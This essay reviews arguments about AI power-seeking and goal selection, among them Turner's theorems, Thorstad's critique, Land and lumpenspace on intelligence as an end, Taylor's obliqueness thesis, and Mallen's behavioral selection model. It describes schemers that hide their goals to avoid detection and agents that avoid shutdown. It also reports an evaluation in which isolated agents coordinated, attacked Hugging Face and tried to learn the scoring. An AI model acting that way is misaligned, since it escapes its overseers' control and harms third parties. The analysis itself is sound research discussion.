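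Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no agent in this framework would prefer any other position to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining it than about agents surrounded by rivals of similar strength. An agent can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that any of them would get whatever topping they asked for, so all of them have absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

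These theorems cannot show that power is a terminal goal, because in them only final outcomes have utility, and positions are valuable only for the outcomes they lead to. One could count having power as part of an outcome, but then some agents would like it for its own sake and others would dislike it. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider an aversion to seeking power as likely as an attraction to it. The theorems also do not support Lučiūnas's premise, since Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change. Whether competition can turn a useful means into an end is a separate question.

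### Thorstad's criticism

Even if power would help most agents achieve their goals, they may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because people also care about fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Thorstad adds that arguments about catastrophic risk from AI must show not only that agents are likely to pursue power, but that many would do so even if it meant permanently disempowering humanity.

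Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not support this stronger claim. The theorems show that most reward functions favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but an agent might keep its options open in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Suppose we put 97 of these states behind the first door in place of A. If every state still gets an independent random utility, 97% of agents will now choose the first door. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then we could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds this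 more plausible, but replies that we then can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either, since to an agent shutdown might be no different from a large Dreamland.

The last criticism is that the number of rearranged reward functions favouring a behaviour does not show how likely that behaviour is. Thorstad imagines assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these numbers produces someone who would rob her, but that does not show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent that has learned its values from reasonably good training may not be at all lucky to lack the values that most rearrangements would give it.

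### When goals can be changed

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the best reply. It drops the assumption that agents behave optimally and considers any process that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. Suppose that every setting that makes the process choose from a set of outcomes A instead of another set B can be rearranged in n ways that make it choose from B, and that no two settings produce the same rearrangement. Then for every setting that leads to A, at least n lead to B.

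The simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a player can either be eaten by a ghost or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player assigns these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The player prefers the ghost in two of the six possible orders and escapes in the other four. The theorem also applies to some learning programs that make mistakes, but not to a program that chooses the ghost whatever its setting.

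This partly answers Thorstad's last criticism, because rearranged reward functions are sometimes settings that engineers could actually choose. A training method is more useful if it can produce agents for many tasks, which usually means that changing the reward changes what the agent does. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and few rewards. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so none of the reward changes they consider can make it go elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away but stays in the first room because the key there is worth more. Swapping the two rewards will send it out to get the sword.

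The same example suggests an answer to the Dreamland problem. The example's rewards depend on items such as keys and swords, so we rearrange the values of these items rather than the values of every possible screen. If all the sheep-counting states have the same items, they also have the same reward, and adding more such states changes nothing. But somebody has to choose which features matter, and the result depends on that choice.

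Engineers who can change a goal also need not choose it at random. They may reject settings that lead to harmful behaviour, and Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results are not worrying if an AI's goals match human interests. Their reply therefore makes it more plausible that capable trained systems tend to seek power, but the probability still depends on which goals training produces.

An incident in July 2026 offers some direct evidence of the behaviour that Bostrom's thesis predicts. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators,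 said in September that they also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because they thought it might be generally useful to the group. But the agents came from one developer and faced similar tasks, so their goals are far from a random sample of possible goals. They also seem to have wanted the infrastructure as a means to other goals.

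## Goals favoured by selection

Competition might turn a means, such as power, into an end. If agents that want something for its own sake leave more successors than agents that want it only as a means, most survivors will eventually have it as a terminal goal. Defenders of this argument usually apply it to intelligence rather than power.

### Possible minds and surviving minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. Logical orthogonality is the claim that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that arbitrary narrow goals would remain a plausible outcome if real systems trained, modified themselves and competed. The essay accepts the first and rejects the second. It argues that in rich environments, agents have an advantage if their goals lead directly to more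 intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world. If competition has an endpoint, it is "neither human morality nor paperclips, but intelligence optimization itself". Such agents might still be dangerous to people or indifferent to them.

This claim about survivors is largely compatible even with Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Selection can favour some goals even if they are no easier to build into an agent, just as birds eat more white moths than black ones where soot covers the trees, although white moths are no harder to make. The essay conflicts with the strong form only where it argues that a narrow goal is itself a burden to a clever agent.

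### Nick Land's version

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his 2013 post "Against Orthogonality", which starts from the means that almost any agent would find useful, often called Omohundro drives after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He also claims that every terminal value in nature began as a means to something else and grew into an end, so that none has arisen "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value".

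Pollack finds it plausible that love, justice and loyalty began as adaptations that helped genes to spread, but objects that Land cannot know that there are no purposes outside nature. Even if Land is right about nature, the argument confuses what helps genes to spread with what an agent uses as a means to its own ends. A liking for sweet things helped babies' ancestors to spread their genes, but babies don't like sweetness for that reason. They like it for its own sake from the start. Evolution therefore shows that selection can create terminal goals, and that it has created many rather than one. It does not show that an agent's own means tend to become its ends.

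Land also changed the story of Gandhi and the pill so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing it means trusting something more than intelligence, and that those who refuse will lose to those who accept.

A paperclip maximiser could treat this pill as an ordinary gamble. Suppose it will make a million paperclips without the pill, ten million if it takes the pill and keeps its goal, and none if the pill changes its goal. It should take the pill if it has more than a 10% chance of keeping its goal. If it took twenty such pills, each with a 90% chance of preserving its goal, it would have only a 12% chance of still wanting paperclips at the end. So a maximiser might lose its goal by pursuing it sensibly. But we can't infer from this what it would want instead, and different maximisers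 might end up with different goals.

### When an agent's concepts change

lumpenspace's main reason for expecting narrow goals to lose is that they are costly to keep. A paperclip is a piece of bent wire that people recognise at their own scale. An agent with a much deeper theory of matter would have to keep translating between that theory and the old idea of a paperclip. It would also have to go on wanting paperclips after learning that it did so only by an accident of training, and to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive. Meanwhile, it would face rivals without these burdens.

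The essay cites human history as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background, and a desire for status has led to rockets and category theory. This is good evidence that goals can extend far beyond their origins, but weaker evidence that they converge, because the essay's own examples of human concerns are as varied as monasteries, animal welfare and fictional characters.

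Translating the goal may also take little effort. Physicists who know that a cup is mostly empty space have no trouble finding one. An agent that wants intelligence would have to translate its goal too, since defining more intelligence is at least as hard as defining another paperclip. It would have to decide, for example, whether a fast mind with poor concepts is more intelligent than a slow one with good concepts. If that effort did matter, selection would favour any goal that is easy to state in basic physics, such as collecting hydrogen atoms, rather than intelligence in particular.

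Knowing that a goal arose by accident also gives an agent no motive to abandon it. Parents can accept that their love for their children came from evolution and still love them.

Jessica Taylor also thinks that changing concepts change values, but does not expect all agents to end up with the same ones. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, compares three views:

- On the orthogonal view, values are basically independent of intelligence.
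- On the diagonal view, which Taylor attributes to Land, final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases.
- On the oblique view, which is Taylor's own, greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all the same.

Taylor denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. One argument uses the mathematics of expected utility. An agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

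Σ_w P(w) U(a, w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might be. Multiplying P(w) by some positive number and dividing U(a, w) by the same number leaves the product unchanged. So an agent with different beliefs and different values can make exactly the same choices.

Suppose a machine can build a northern factory, which will make ten paperclips only if the ore is in the north, or a southern one, which will make six only if the ore is in the south. It assigns each location a probability of 1/2 and values each paperclip at 1, so the factories are worth 5 and 3. A second machine assigns the north a probability of 2/3 and the south 1/3, but values paperclips half as much if the ore is in the north. For this machine, the factories are worth 2/3 × 10 × 1/2 = 10/3 and 1/3 × 6 = 2. Both values are two-thirds of the first machine's, so the machines always agree about what to build.

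Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do as well. But the example shows only that an observer cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour. The two would still be distinct in a machine that stored its probabilities and utilities in separate files. Taylor considers another argument stronger. No agent can follow the utility axioms perfectly in a complex world, because the calculations are too hard, but more intelligent agents can come closer, so their preferences will tend to be more consistent. This does connect intelligence to values, but it does not determine what the utility function values.

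Taylor models the rest on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market where programs bet against one another. The market's probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved need not approach any particular value, but they become more consistent with its other probabilities as it runs. If values behave like this, reflection will revise them without determining where they end up. Taylor guesses that values are about three degrees from the diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

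The oblique view predicts that very intelligent agents will not want exactly what they wanted when they were simpler, but it gives no reason to think they will all share a terminal goal.

### A disadvantage of one per cent

A small model shows how much a slight cost could matter. Suppose equal numbers of two types of agent compete. One type wants paperclips and the other wants intelligence, and in each generation the paperclip type leaves 1% fewer successors because of the cost of keeping its goal. After n generations, its share of the population is

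0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ)

After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366, so the share is 0.366/1.366, or 26.8%. The table compares this with the share under a disadvantage of 0.01%.

| Generations | Paperclip share, 1% cost | Paperclip share, 0.01% cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.8% | 49.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 48.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 47.5% |

A steady disadvantage of 1% is therefore enough to make the paperclip type very rare, though slowly. If that type had started with 999 agents for every one of the other type, it would have kept its majority for almost 700 generations.

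The result also depends on translation using resources in proportion to the agent's size. Defining a paperclip might take about the same amount of computing however many factories the agent owns. Suppose both types double their resources every generation, and translation uses a fixed amount, equal to 1% of the paperclip type's resources at first. That amount is about 0.5% of its resources in the next generation and 0.25% in the one after that. The type's share never falls much below 49.5%, however long the competition lasts. lumpenspace does not estimate how much translation would use or how that amount would grow, and the argument depends on both.

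### Wanting intelligence or needing it

Suppose now that the paperclip type pays no translation cost. It knows that a cleverer agent could make more paperclips, so it spends its resources on research and growth and puts off making any paperclips. Selection depends on what agents do. If W is the average number of successors an agent leaves and p is the share of the population that wants intelligence for itself, then in the next generation

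p′ / (1 − p′) = [W(intelligence) / W(paperclips)] × p / (1 − p)

If the two types act alike in every situation that affects their success, their values of W are equal and p never changes. Competition could then make every survivor extremely intelligent without changing the proportion that want intelligence for its own sake.

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He writes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while others struggle to use expansion as a means without compromising their values. He attributes a similar pattern in nature to evolution's failure to produce agents that reason well about consequences. If people ever build systems that can expand simply because it is useful, he expects natural selection to stop favouring those that value expansion for its own sake.

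Wanting intelligence for itself could even be a disadvantage. Suppose an agent that spends a fraction x of its resources on research, and the rest on factories, multiplies its resources each generation by

1 + 4x(1 − x)

The best choice is to spend half on research, which doubles the agent's resources each generation. An agent that enjoys research and spends 60% on it multiplies them by only 1.96. If it starts with the same resources as a patient paperclip maximiser that spends half, it will have only about 12% of their combined resources after 100 generations. An agent that wanted as much intelligence as possible in the long run would avoid overspending on research, but only by acting exactly like the paperclip maximiser.

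An impatient paperclip maximiser does fare worse than the other type. If it turns 1% of its resources into paperclips every generation, it has the same disadvantage as in the first model and becomes rare. But this is selection for patience, and a patient paperclip maximiser would survive it.

lumpenspace accepts that an agent can do science and collect computers without valuing either for its own sake. The essay replies that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up through reflection, changes of concepts and unexpected events. An agent that has to work out afresh why intelligence is useful may sometimes get the answer wrong, whereas one that simply wants intelligence cannot make that mistake. This is a reasonable answer for agents that make such errors. As they become better at planning, however, they should make fewer of them, so the advantage should shrink with the very intelligence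 that is supposed to create it.

### An early winner and a swarm of ants

Competition might also end before it has removed the narrow goals. In the 1% model, paperclip agents still make up 38% of the population after fifty generations. If a random agent then took control of everything, there would be a 38% chance that it wanted paperclips. With no rivals left, it could keep that goal even if doing so had some drawbacks.

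lumpenspace considers this the strongest objection and replies that sole control "is not a retirement plan". The winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. All this takes intelligence, and a real neural network might drift away from its original goal in the meantime. In discussing the essay, lumpenspace compares the winner to the British Empire, which helped to produce the Industrial Revolution and later stagnated and dissolved.

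The reply shows that the winner would need to be intelligent, but not that it would come to want intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could be intelligent and still want only paperclips. Drift is a more serious problem for the objection, but a goal could drift in any direction unless something pushed it towards intelligence. The proposed push was competition, which might return if the winner's descendants became independent enough to compete with one another. The objection therefore succeeds only if the winner can copy its goal accurately and keep control of its copies.

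A reader of the essay raised the opposite possibility, that competition might not favour great intelligence. Ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings, even though they evolve slowly. Small programs could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors. A huge number of varied, fast-changing programs might then defeat a few brilliant ones.

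lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people to control the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but the reader's programs would adapt much faster. Bacteria are a closer comparison, since they are far less intelligent than the people who design antibiotics and still evolve resistance to them. Whether intelligence wins depends on how much an extra unit of it costs and what the agent could have bought instead, such as another thousand copies of itself.

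### Selection during training

Competition between AI systems with different goals is still mostly hypothetical, but training already selects among patterns inside a single system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) describes this selection as competition between the patterns. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation for X is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to X.

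Mallen's main example is a program that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Higher reward gives a pattern more influence over the program when people put it to use, and that influence could later lead to something else, such as more paperclips. Three kinds of motivation can produce the most successful behaviour in this simple model:

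| Motivation | What it seeks for its own sake | Why training favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence itself | It aims at the cause of its own selection, or at selection itself |
| Schemer | A later result, such as paperclips | It needs influence to get that result |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model | Together these produce high reward |

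A schemer that wants paperclips can do as well in training as a fitness-seeker, which wants influence for its own sake. Behavioural selection alone therefore does not determine whether a system wants influence as a means or as an end. Mallen adds that other features of training might favour one over the other. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would make a system seek influence, so schemers may be more common. But a fitness-seeker does not have to work out why influence is useful, so its reasoning may be faster.

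One of these tie-breakers resembles Land's idea of an overgrown means. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except get reward, the parts of it that would act on its original goal go unused and may waste away, leaving a system whose only goal is reward. A means could plausibly become an end this way, but the new end is whatever the training exercised, which here is reward and not intelligence. Different training could produce a different end.

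Developers can also create situations in which the motivations lead to different acts, for instance by credibly offering a system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward will accept, and the developers will then try to remove this tendency before releasing the system. A system that wants influence will refuse so that it isn't detected, and so will a competent schemer. This test can select against reward as a terminal goal, but it cannot distinguish wanting influence for its own sake from wanting it as a means to making paperclips.

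In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen writes that reflection, which the model leaves out, might be the main cause of what AI systems want. He also expects culture to matter, as it does for people, once systems can remember and communicate over long periods. Human motives give a further reason to doubt that selection ends in a single goal. Mallen points out that people differ in their curiosity, appetite for risk, and desire for status and children, although all these motives were selected for in at least some of their ancestors.

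### What would test the claim

lumpenspace lists several findings that would count against the essay:

- Increasingly capable models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards expanding their options.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments.
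- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AI systems.
- A single agent locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

The essay says which findings would refute it, which is useful and unusual for an essay of this kind, but most of them are hard to recognise without a definition of a goal. If we define an agent's goal as whatever best predicts its behaviour, a paperclip maximiser that spends centuries on research will look as if its goal has drifted towards intelligence. This would seem to support the essay even though the agent's terminal goal had never changed.

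To test the claim, we have to define a terminal goal by what an agent would choose when intelligence no longer helps it get anything else. We also have to measure intelligence separately from success. The essay describes intelligence as "fitness across niches", and if that were the definition, the claim that competition across many niches favours intelligence would be trivially true.

Researchers could then let simulated agents with many different starting goals compete for several hundred generations. At regular intervals, they could remove copies of some agents from the competition and let each copy choose between using its remaining resources to get what its ancestors wanted and using them to become more intelligent just before shutting down for good. The copies would leave no successors, so their choices could not affect the competition. Researchers could use a second population that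 changed in the same ways but did not compete to estimate how much of any shift was due to drift.

If the essay is right, the proportion of agents choosing intelligence should rise faster in the competing population than in the other one. If competition only makes agents better at using intelligence, the competing agents will become more intelligent, but the proportion should not rise any faster.

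A further test would let each copy increase either its own intelligence or, by a larger amount, that of an unrelated rival. Agents that all wanted there to be as much intelligence as possible would help the rival, and their goals would have the same content. But agents that gave their discoveries to rivals during the competition would tend to lose, so selection is more likely to favour agents that each want intelligence for themselves. The goals of these agents would have the same form but different content.
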